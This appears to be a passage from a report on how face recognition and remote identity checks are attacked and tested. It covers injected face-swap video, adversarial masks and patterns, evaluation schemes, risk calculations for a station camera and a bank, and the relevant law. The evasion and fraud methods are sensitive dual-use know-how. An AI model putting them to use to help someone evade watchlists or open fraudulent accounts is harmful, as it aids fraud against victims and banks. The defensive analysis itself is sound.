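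In the first round of RIVR, the median liveness product detected only 53% of presentations of the most successful kind of attack (Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*). If that kind of fake also matched the victim's face 90% of the time, 42% of attempts would pass both the liveness check and the face match. Injection detection wouldn't help, because the video does come from the camera.

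A product that missed 47% of one kind of attack would fail FIDO's test if the laboratory included that attack. The two results can differ because the attacks, the products and the task were different. The RIVR figure covers only the liveness check, for the worst kind of attack, while in FIDO's test the face matcher can also reject the fake.

Results also varied greatly among the 6 active and 12 passive products in RIVR. An active product from Identy.io accepted no attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. But it rejected 6% of genuine users, which was above the DHS limit. Biometric Update's *Aware reveals double results in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that only one active product, from Idemia Public Security, met every limit. A vendor that advertises a low rate of accepted attacks should therefore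 also state how often it rejects genuine users.

Real users went through the whole recording process in the active tests, while the passive products analysed stored samples (Identy.io's *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026)). So the passive results don't show whether customers could use the app successfully.

### Why good face matching doesn't settle the question

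Face matching did far better than liveness detection in RIVR. The products detected 99.99% of impostors in more than 7.8 million comparisons, but the impostor images were ordinary selfies of other people. A face-swapped video is made to look like the victim, and a more accurate matcher may be more likely to accept a good one. The 99.99% result is therefore consistent with the assumption that a fake matches 90% of the time.

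Attackers can improve their chances even without generated video by choosing an impostor from a demographic group similar to the target's. On the median product, such impostors produced 11 times as many false matches, and only 7 of 16 products kept their false match rate acceptably low (Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*).

Only the document check can stop a fraudster who puts their own photograph on a forged document. The median document product in RIVR missed 13% of fraudulent documents, about seven times the 1.8% in the invented example, so a bank that strengthens its liveness check may just push fraudsters towards forged documents.

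The same kind of multiplication gives an estimate of how many genuine users pass every check. In RIVR, the median product accepted 99% of genuine users in face matching, 96% in the liveness check and 79% in the document check. Multiplying these rates gives 75%, which agrees with DHS's statement that about one in four genuine users failed to complete the process. Most of those failures came from the document check, but each additional check will turn away some more genuine users.

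### What an injection test covers

CEN approved CEN/TS 18099 as a provisional document in October 2024 for an initial three years, with a consultation after two years on whether to make it a full European Standard. ISO/IEC lists its international successor as a working draft, which is an early stage, and publication is planned for 2027, according to trade press reports.

The draft is the clearest public description of such a test, though its figures may change and may differ from CEN's. At the basic level, the vendor can certify its own product without anyone attacking it. At the substantial level, the whole evaluation takes an evaluator about 25 working days and uses at least ten kinds of false media and two injection methods. The high level requires at least 15 kinds of media, three methods and 30 days. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a certificate that doesn't state the level.

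If an attack works once and the evaluator can repeat it, the product has a vulnerability. The evaluator then scores how hard the attack was instead of estimating its success rate, adding points for time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment, access to the product, access to the victim's face and human supervision. Each factor counts once for developing the attack and once for repeating it.

Suppose an expert needs ten working days to develop an attack, and someone with moderate skill can repeat it in a few hours. Development scores 6 points for time and 5 for expertise, and repetition scores 3 and 2. If everything else is easy to get and nobody supervises the session, the total is 16. The draft classes 10 to 19 points as basic, so a product fooled by this attack would fail at the substantial level. The draft classes 40 points or more as high, and a product fooled by such an attack can still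 pass at the substantial level, with the attack listed as a remaining risk.

An attack can quickly become easier once the method is for sale, as it was in the Changsha case. If a fraudster can buy a tool within a day and use it within an hour, with no expertise or special equipment, the same attack scores only 1 point. A buyer of an identity check system should therefore ask which successful attacks the evaluator excluded as too difficult, and whether any have become easier since the test.

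The draft also lets evaluators skip creating false media if they can't get any false video into the system in the time available. The product then passes because it blocked the injection methods, but its ability to recognise a generated face remains untested. When a fraudster later finds an injection method that works, the bank will have no evidence of whether the product can detect the fake.

The evaluator also runs at least 300 genuine transactions to check that a product doesn't pass by rejecting everyone. The draft recommends that the product reject no more than 15% of them. That limit is loose for a bank, which could lose about one in seven real applicants at this step. The draft doesn't cover the cryptographic protection of the video, so a specialist has to test that separately.

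Laboratories already offer tests against the European document. The US laboratory iBeta began offering them in June 2026, up to Level 3 (Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026)). iProov (2025) says its product passed at "Level 4 (High)" in a test by Ingenium, while the ISO/IEC draft calls its third level "high". The level numbers may not mean the same thing, so buyers should compare the number of attack types and methods in the laboratories' reports.

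Other schemes require less evidence of protection against injection attacks. The FIDO Alliance requires the vendor to document its protection, and the laboratory checks the document without attacking the product. Version 5.0 of the requirements increases the number of test subjects at Level 2 and tightens the limits on ordinary recognition errors, but the conference report does not mention a laboratory injection test.

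NIST's guidelines now include controls against injection and forged media, according to iProov, which has a commercial interest in them. Schuckers says the guidelines also require an independent evaluation of the biometrics. A service that follows them should have defences against injection, but a bank would still need a laboratory report to know how well those defences work.

In *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?*, Haider suggests that buyers ask which platforms and injection methods the laboratory tested, and when. Haider works for a company that sells identity checks, but the questions would be just as useful to customers of its competitors.

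### The new deepfake tests

In September 2026, DHS extended RIVR to AI-generated documents and deepfakes (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). The extension, RIVR-X, is meant to find out which face-generation methods are hard to detect and whether a detector that works on one method also works on others. DHS expected to open applications in December and continue testing into 2027.

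Each participating vendor has to supply 1,000 deepfake images that its own product detects but that might fool others. This should reveal detectors that work only on familiar fakes. But because the supplier's product already detects each of these images, the most dangerous fakes, which fool every product, can enter the test only if someone else supplies them. DHS has asked other organisations for data, so the value of the results will depend partly on what those organisations contribute.

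Detecting a deepfake image is also only one part of stopping an attack. The published plan describes collections of images, not attempts to replace the camera feed during a session, so a good RIVR-X result would not show that a system can detect injection. The result also might not carry over to video, where a detector can examine movement but has to cope with compression.

DHS will publish the RIVR-2 results under code names unless a vendor chooses to identify itself. It plans to make company names standard in the third round. Until then, a bank has to ask each vendor whether it took part and which code name it had. ISO/IEC's *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, a planned standard for testing deepfake detectors, is so far only an approved project.

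### Optimised changes remain largely untested

None of these tests requires an attack optimised against a recognition or liveness model. A FIDO laboratory could include one among the four kinds of attack it tailors to the product, but AdvColor's coloured light or a pair of patterned glasses would be an unusual choice, because FIDO's test concentrates on attacks that need little expertise.

The ISO/IEC draft lists replayed recordings, edited pictures, face swaps and fully synthetic faces among its examples of injected media. It also tells evaluators to consider media adapted to a particular product's detection methods, which could include optimised changes. Laboratory staff decide whether to try such changes, and they have only a few weeks for the whole evaluation.

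The omission matters more for injection than for presentation, because faint changes to an injected video don't have to survive printing or filming. A fraudster could use them to make a generated face look genuine to a detector. This might work even on a detector the fraudster has never seen, because changes that fool one fake-image detector can also fool others. Video compression on the way to the bank might remove some of the changes. No known fraud has depended on this technique, but the tests above would not show whether a product is vulnerable to it.

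A bank can commission an additional test to find out whether adversarial changes help generated video pass its identity check. The laboratory would take generated videos that the product rejects and make two altered copies of each, one with changes optimised on surrogate models and one with random changes of the same strength. It would then run all three versions through complete sessions, first with injection detection switched off and then with it on. The first run shows whether the optimised changes help a fake pass the face match and liveness check, and the random copies show how much of that effect comes from disturbing the picture at all. The second run shows how many complete attacks succeed, so the bank doesn't have to assume that the checks are independent.

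## Ranking the threats and choosing defences: two worked examples

Banks and police forces have limited budgets, so they need a way to compare threats that differ in how common, reliable and harmful they are. A bank that pays for a test of adversarial changes has less to spend on checking documents or watching new accounts, and a police force that buys more cameras may have to put off buying newer software.

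### A method for ranking threats

A simple method is to estimate the harm each threat would cause over a fixed period:

R = n · s · (1 − d) · h

Here n is the number of attempts, s is the chance that one attempt fools the system, d is the chance that someone notices a successful attempt in time to prevent the harm, and h is the harm if nobody does. With 200 attempts a year, a 5% success rate, a 50% chance that someone notices in time and $1,000 of harm if nobody does, R is $5,000 a year.

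Published success rates are often too high to use as s because, as Borsukiewicz and colleagues note, digital attacks are hard to carry over to physical objects. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) adds that flat accessories work less well on commercial systems and that anti-spoofing software can detect them.

If attempts aren't independent, the formula still gives the right average, but the harm may come in bursts. A bank might lose nothing for two years and then lose a great deal in the month after someone starts selling a new injection tool. It is therefore worth recalculating R with a low and a high value for each uncertain number, and doing more research on any number that changes the ranking.

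Defences also have a cost for honest users. If m honest people use the system, a defence wrongly stops a share e of them, and each wrong stop costs k, the cost is

m · e · k

A defence is worth having if it lowers total R by more than this amount plus its price. The share e needs a separate estimate for each demographic group, because it can be high for a small group even when the average is low.

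### Threats to a corridor camera

In this example, a fixed watchlist camera in a station corridor films 100,000 passes, 50 of them by people on the watchlist. These figures and all the other inputs are assumptions. In the table, a harm of 1 means that one listed person walks past unrecognised once.

| Threat | Attempts (assumed) | Success (assumed) | Noticed in time (assumed) | Harm per success (assumed) | Expected harm |
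|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap, scarf or ordinary mask | 10 | 20% | 5% | 1 | 1.9 |
| Insider removes someone from the watchlist | 0.05 | 90% | 20% | 10 | 0.36 |
| Mask with an optimised pattern | 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 1 | 0.23 |
| Attacker takes over the camera | 0.01 | 30% | 50% | 40 | 0.06 |
| Lookalike gets an innocent person blamed | 0.01 | 10% | 50% | 5 | 0.0025 |

An attack succeeds if it hides someone the camera would otherwise have found. The 20% for ordinary coverings is slightly above the highest rate a plain mask achieved in the corridor test by Zolfi and colleagues. The 50% for the optimised mask is close to the rate a phone-screen pattern achieved against a commercial camera. The corridor test's rate of 29 in 30 would be too high an estimate because it came from a white-box attack.

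About 40 of the 50 listed people wear no disguise. If the camera misses 21% of them, as NeoFace did at the Metropolitan Police's threshold, it misses about eight, more than three times the total for all five attacks. The operator should improve ordinary recognition first, for instance with better lighting or a lower camera. These changes would probably make most disguises less effective too.

Optimised masks would overtake ordinary coverings in the ranking if more than about four people wore them, which could happen quickly if someone sold copies.

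### Seven matches or three

The operator can make evasion harder at no cost in equipment by changing the persistence rule. Under a 3-of-10 rule, an evader has to spoil eight frames in every ten instead of four. The binomial formula gives the chance that a single ten-frame window triggers an alert, if frames are independent:

| Face | Frames that match | 7-of-10 rule | 3-of-10 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
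| Stranger | 1% (assumed) | About 1 in a trillion | 0.011% |
| Listed person in the optimised mask | 5.72% | 0.00002% | 1.7% |
| Listed person in a weaker disguise | 30% (assumed) | 1.1% | 62% |
| Listed person with a bare face | 74.83% | 77% | Over 99.9% |

If 10,000 strangers each supplied one window, the 3-of-10 rule would raise about one false alarm and the 7-of-10 rule almost none. But a walk contains many windows. Over a 100-frame walk, a stranger has about a 0.3% chance of triggering the 3-of-10 rule at least once, so 10,000 strangers would cause about 30 false alarms.

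Suppose ten of the 100,000 people are on the list and wear a disguise that lets 30% of frames match. Over 100 frames, the 7-of-10 rule would find about three of them and the 3-of-10 rule would find practically all ten. Finding the other seven would add about 300 false alarms, or 43 for each extra person.

A higher similarity threshold could improve that ratio. False alarms under a 3-of-10 rule fall roughly with the cube of the frame-level false match rate, because a stranger needs three false matches close together to trigger one. If a higher threshold cut the false match rate from 1% to 0.3%, the 300 false alarms would fall to about nine. Even if it also cut the disguised person's match rate from 30% to 20%, that person would still trigger an alert on at least 98% of walks.

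The cube also magnifies differences between groups. If 1% of frames falsely match for one group and 3% for another, the second group gets 24 times as many false alarms per window. At a low threshold, Apollo 4's false alert rates for Black and White participants differed by a factor of almost 30. An operator should therefore measure false alarms by group before adopting a looser rule.

These figures assume that frames are independent, but in practice matches cluster. In the extreme case, where 1% of strangers resemble someone on the list in every frame, the camera would raise 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 passes under either rule. The safest comparison is to replay recorded walks under both rules, with thresholds set so that each rule gives the same number of false alarms.

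### Other defences for the corridor

Adding cameras helps if an evasion that works at one may fail at another. Someone with a 30% chance of triggering an alert at one camera has a 66% chance of triggering at least one alert across three, if the results are independent (1 − 0.7³). The chance stays at 30% if a pattern that fools the model at one camera fools it at all of them, so three cameras at different heights and angles should work better than three at the same height and angle. Each camera also adds false alarms and films more people who aren't on any watchlist.

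Newer software made several disguises much less effective in the gate test with 39 people. But benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to which product will resist optimised patterns. *RobFR* (2020), a benchmark of attacks on face recognition, found that the highly accurate ArcFace and CosFace training methods did not make models more robust. The network's architecture mattered more, and larger networks were usually more resistant. Updating the software also changes the scores, so the operator has to reset the threshold and repeat the checks for each group.

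Human review reduces the harm from false alarms, because an officer can compare the two pictures before stopping anyone. It doesn't reduce misses, because the reviewer never sees a person the system fails to recognise. A looser rule with careful review can therefore find more disguised people than a strict rule, but only if reviewers have time. Assuming each takes 20 seconds to review, 300 false alarms would take 100 minutes, spread unpredictably over the period.

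Digital mask replacement counters patterned masks by finding the mask in each frame and drawing a plain blue one over it before recognition. In Zolfi and colleagues' digital tests on about 10,000 images of 100 people, this raised the recognition rate from 0.4% to 65.5%, and on faces taken from the corridor videos it raised the rate from 5.72% to 57.3%. They did not report how many people the system would have identified over a whole walk after replacement. But when people wore real plain blue masks, the system recognised them in 53% of frames and failed to identify at most 5 of 30, so replacement would probably have exposed most of the wearers of patterned masks.

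Replacing masks in the image should barely affect recognition of honest mask wearers, because the model recognised people in randomly coloured masks about as often as people in blue ones. Recognition would get worse if the software mistook a beard or a veil for a mask and painted over a visible part of the face. Operators would need to check whether such errors vary by sex, religion and skin colour.

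Storing a masked version of each watchlist photograph is simpler. In the same researchers' digital tests, this improved recognition of people in plain masks but lowered the average similarity of bare faces from 0.73 to 0.68. The drop affects everyone without a mask, and in most seasons they would far outnumber the people wearing one.

### Threats to remote account opening

The second example is a bank that receives 100,000 applications a year through its phone app. Each false account costs the bank and the victim a combined $2,000 unless someone notices it in time. All inputs are again assumptions.

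| Threat | Attempts (assumed) | Success (assumed) | Noticed in time (assumed) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real person, recruited or deceived | 100 | 75% | 20% | $120,000 |
| Forged document with the fraudster's own face | 300 | 12% | 30% | $50,400 |
| Injected face-swap video | 1,000 | 1.8% | 30% | $25,200 |
| Photo, mask or screen in front of the camera | 200 | 4% | 30% | $11,200 |
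| Dishonest employee approves a false account | 10 | 90% | 50% | $9,000 |
| Injected video with optimised changes | 5 | 5% | 30% | $350 |

Some of the success rates are based on test results. A recruited person should pass as often as any genuine user, which was about 75% of the time in the US government's RIVR tests. The median document product in those tests missed 13% of fraudulent documents, and a forger showing their own face will usually pass the other checks. The 1.8% for injected video comes from the invented chain of three checks in the previous section.

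The five-to-one ratio of injected to presented fakes has weak support. Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood* quotes Verifyo's marketing head, Victor Mendez, who cites a report that injection was about five times as frequent as presentation in 2022. A bank's own records would be a better source, although they omit undetected fakes.

On these assumptions, more than half of the loss comes from real people in front of real cameras, as in the Ningbo case. But the ranking could change quickly if fraudsters got hold of an injection method that the product never detected. The success rate for face-swap video would then rise from 1.8% to 18%, and the expected loss from $25,200 to $252,000.

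### Device checks, challenges and limits

Suppose a better check of the applicant's device cuts the share of injected videos that escape detection from 10% to 2%, saving the bank about $20,000 a year. If the check also rejects 1% of honest applicants, it turns away about 980 people. At $50 of lost profit each, that costs $49,000, more than twice the saving.

The result reverses if the bank sends those applicants to a second check at $5 each, or about $4,900 in total. Haider suggests a fresh recording on another device, a call to a phone number the bank has verified through another source, or a visit to a branch. People with old or modified phones are the most likely to face this extra step, so it will affect poorer customers more.

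Randomised challenges stop prepared videos but not live face swaps. They are also harder for people who can't see or hear the prompts or move as asked, so a bank needs another way to verify those applicants.

Limits on attempts are most useful against attackers who learn from the system's responses. The synthetic faces that fooled Amazon's service took 100 queries per target. With three attempts per identity, an attacker would need 34 identities to make that many queries through the bank. The forehead patch of Kaznacheev and colleagues took at least 10,000 queries, which would require more than 3,300 identities. But an attacker may be able to query a supplier's public service or a copy of the model instead, where the bank's limits don't apply.

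Because a fraudster can switch identities, the bank should also count attempts per phone, network address and face. A limit per phone can lock out families who share one. If each attempt had an independent 75% chance of success, 98% of honest applicants would get through within three attempts. But someone with a worn identity card or a poor camera may fail every time.

Limits on new accounts reduce the harm from every threat in the table. Haider recommends low transfer limits at first and an extra check before the first large withdrawal. If these measures cut the average loss from $2,000 to $300, the expected total falls from about $216,000 to $32,000. No improvement to the face check could reduce the total as much, because most of the assumed loss comes from recruited people and forged documents. The limits are a nuisance for a customer who needs to pay a deposit on a flat, and a serious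 problem for one who has no other bank account, such as a recent immigrant.

Mendez proposes using a signed statement of identity, rather than the camera, as the main evidence. A government or other issuer signs the statement, and the bank checks the signature mathematically. Reading the signed data on a passport chip works on the same principle and could remove most of the threats in the forged-document row. A signature proves that the data are genuine, but the bank still has to establish that the applicant is the person described. Signed data would not have stopped the Ningbo office, whose recruits handed over real identity cards. People without a chip document or a suitable phone would need an alternative.

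### Warning signs for reviewers

Some fraud becomes visible only when a person or program compares the video with the rest of the application. FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, issued an alert on 13 November 2024 with nine warning signs of deepfake fraud:

1. The customer's photo shows signs of alteration or doesn't fit other details, such as their age.
2. The customer's identity documents contradict each other.
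3. The customer uses a third-party webcam plugin during a live check, or tries to switch to another means of communication because of suspicious technical glitches.
4. The customer declines multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code.
5. The photo matches one in an online gallery of AI-generated faces.
6. Deepfake detection software flags the photo or video.
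7. Other software flags the customer's written answers as possibly AI-generated.
8. The customer's location or device doesn't fit their identity documents.
9. A new or little-used account makes rapid transactions, sends large sums to risky payees such as gambling sites, or has many reversed or rejected payments.

The third and eighth signs are the most useful against injected video. The fifth sign detects only invented faces, so it would miss a face swap that uses a real victim's photo. The fourth would not have exposed the Changsha gang, because the gang had its victims' codes.

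FinCEN stresses that no single sign proves fraud. In the table above, about 1.6% of applications are fraudulent. If a sign appears in 40% of those and 5% of honest ones, an application with that sign has only a 12% chance of being fraudulent. With two such signs, the chance is 51% if they occur independently. But an honest person who works abroad may well apply from an unexpected country and on a laptop with webcam software, so two signs together can be weaker evidence than this calculation suggests. Foreign residents and migrants would face most of the resulting false alarms.

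FinCEN also reports that institutions often detect false documents when they review account-opening files a second time, so the bank should keep the recording, the device data and the reason for its decision. Haider argues that asking staff to spot deepfakes by eye is unfair and unreliable. He would have staff check whether the software flagged the device or camera, whether the applicant's details are consistent, and whether the case needs a second step.

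### Defences inside the model

Adversarial training, pattern detection and consistency checks between frames could in principle protect either system. Adversarial training shows a model attacked images while it is learning. For each training image x, of a person y, a program searches for the small change δ that causes the largest error L, and the training then adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce that error:

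minimise over θ: E[max L(F_θ(x + δ), y)], with |δ| ≤ ε for every pixel

The tests in *RobFR* allowed each pixel to change by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255 (about 3%) and used nine rounds of search per image. Training on attacked images made the models more robust but less accurate on ordinary photographs. In their survey, Kilany and Mahfouz attribute the loss of accuracy to distortions in the embedding space, and note that this training takes longer and protects poorly against kinds of attack it did not include.

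TRADES, a variant designed to balance accuracy and robustness, did slightly better than the standard method in *RobFR*. In *FrameShield* (2025), which trained a model to find unusual events in video, TRADES recovered a little accuracy but made the model noticeably less robust. Neither result shows which method would suit a commercial face recognition product.

Changes of 3% are a reasonable model of faint alterations to an injected video but a poor model of a printed mask, which can turn a light pixel dark. Adversarial training therefore suits the bank better than the station, unless the training includes worn patterns. Zolfi and colleagues proposed training on images of people in adversarial masks but did not test it. There also appears to be little evidence on whether the loss of accuracy is the same for every demographic group.

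Pattern detection looks for the attack itself. Some programs remove a suspicious patch from the image, while others reject the image. FaceGuard, described by Kilany and Mahfouz, detects altered faces and cleans only those, so it leaves most honest users' images unchanged. Kilany and Mahfouz report high detection accuracy but warn that such systems can overfit to the attacks in their training data.

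A detector can be useful at a bank, which can ask an applicant to remove a scarf and try again. In a corridor, the only way to respond to a suspicious pattern is to stop the person. Detectors might also flag patterned scarves, medical masks and religious face coverings, so honest people who wear them would be stopped more often than others.

Consistency checks rely on video having many frames. Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, tested one version on models that recognise actions, not faces. They took 1,900 videos that four models all classified correctly and added faint changes optimised over the whole sequence. Accuracy fell to between 0.3% and 8.3%. When they shuffled the frames, it rose above 50% for three of the four models, and the attack had almost no effect on two of them.

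Shuffling frames would do little for most face recognition systems, because they process each frame separately. A more relevant check is whether the embeddings stay close to each other throughout a recording. A live face swap may slip when the head turns, making the embeddings jump suddenly, but a worn mask moves with the face and would pass. Bad light and a shaking hand also cause jumps, so a strict limit would reject honest people with cheap phones.

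### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail once attackers find out how it works. The table shows what the evidence covers and what an informed attacker might try.

| Defence | Tested against an attacker who knew of it? | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Looser persistence rule | No | Cover the face in nearly every frame |
| Newer recognition model | Not in the gate test, whose disguises were not optimised | Optimise a pattern on the new model or a similar one |
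| Mask replacement | No | Put the pattern on glasses or the forehead |
| Adversarial training | Yes, with printed glasses in near-infrared | Evade instead of impersonating |
| Pattern detection | Yes, and researchers have bypassed many detectors | Make the pattern less conspicuous |
| Frame shuffling | Only indirectly | Use the same pattern in every frame |
| Device checks | Yes, in laboratory injection tests above the basic level | Buy or develop a new injection method |
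| Random challenges | Yes, with live face swaps | Follow the instructions |
| Limits on new accounts | No | Wait until the limits end |

In the near-infrared test, adversarial training made impersonation much harder, but evasion still nearly always succeeded. Such training may therefore be worth the loss of accuracy at a door or a bank, where impersonation is the main threat, but it would be a poor choice for a watchlist camera, which people mainly try to evade.

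The adversarial mask is a particular problem for mask replacement because its pattern looks like the lower half of a face. Software that doesn't recognise it as a mask will leave it in place. An operator could test this cheaply with a few printed masks.

*IAP* (2025) shows how attackers may respond to pattern detectors. It notes that recent defences focus on the most prominent regions of an image, and presents a patch that people find hard to notice. Such a patch may lose its effect when printed, so it is a greater concern for injected video than for a corridor camera.

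Hwang and colleagues separately tested changes that were identical in every frame, so shuffling can't remove them. These changes fooled the four models in 72% to 92% of videos. An attacker who knew about the shuffling would lose some effectiveness by using these changes but would usually still succeed.

Of the defences, limits on new accounts depend least on secrecy. A fraudster who waits out a six-month limit has to keep the account looking normal the whole time, and the bank has those six months to review the file.

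### Legal duties on robustness

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the main European rule on this subject, does not yet apply. It will require high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their lifecycle, and their instructions to state how accurate they are. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists adversarial examples among the attacks that suppliers must guard against. In the text reproduced by activemind.legal, a legal advice firm, the technical solutions must include measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks. The article sets no minimum score, so a supplier could comply without reaching any particular success rate against patterned masks.

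The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification. The regulation gives late technical standards as one reason for its changes. A system in use by that date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

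A police force in the EU that installs a watchlist camera in early 2027 could therefore have more than three years to meet Article 15. A shop that installs the same camera might never have to, if the design stays the same. Replacing the recognition model might count as a significant change, so an operator should check with its supplier before updating. The Act doesn't govern police cameras in London, because the UK is outside the EU.

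Annex III excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, so Article 15 would not normally cover the bank's selfie check, even after 2027. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't mention adversarial examples, but it already requires security appropriate to the risk whenever an organisation processes personal data, which covers both the selfie check and the station camera.

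Lawyers and engineers may also use "robustness" differently. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes deliberate attacks from natural changes in the data. Article 15 of the Act covers adversarial examples in its paragraph on cybersecurity, so a supplier's certificate of robustness could cover dim light and blurred frames but not patterned glasses. A contract should name both natural changes and deliberate attacks.

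In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to have risk-based procedures for checking customers and to report suspicious activity. In its alert, FinCEN reminds banks of these duties and recommends live checks and multifactor authentication, but sets no technical standard for resisting attacks. FinCEN also asks banks to put the term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in reports of suspected deepfakes, which lets investigators group related cases from different banks.
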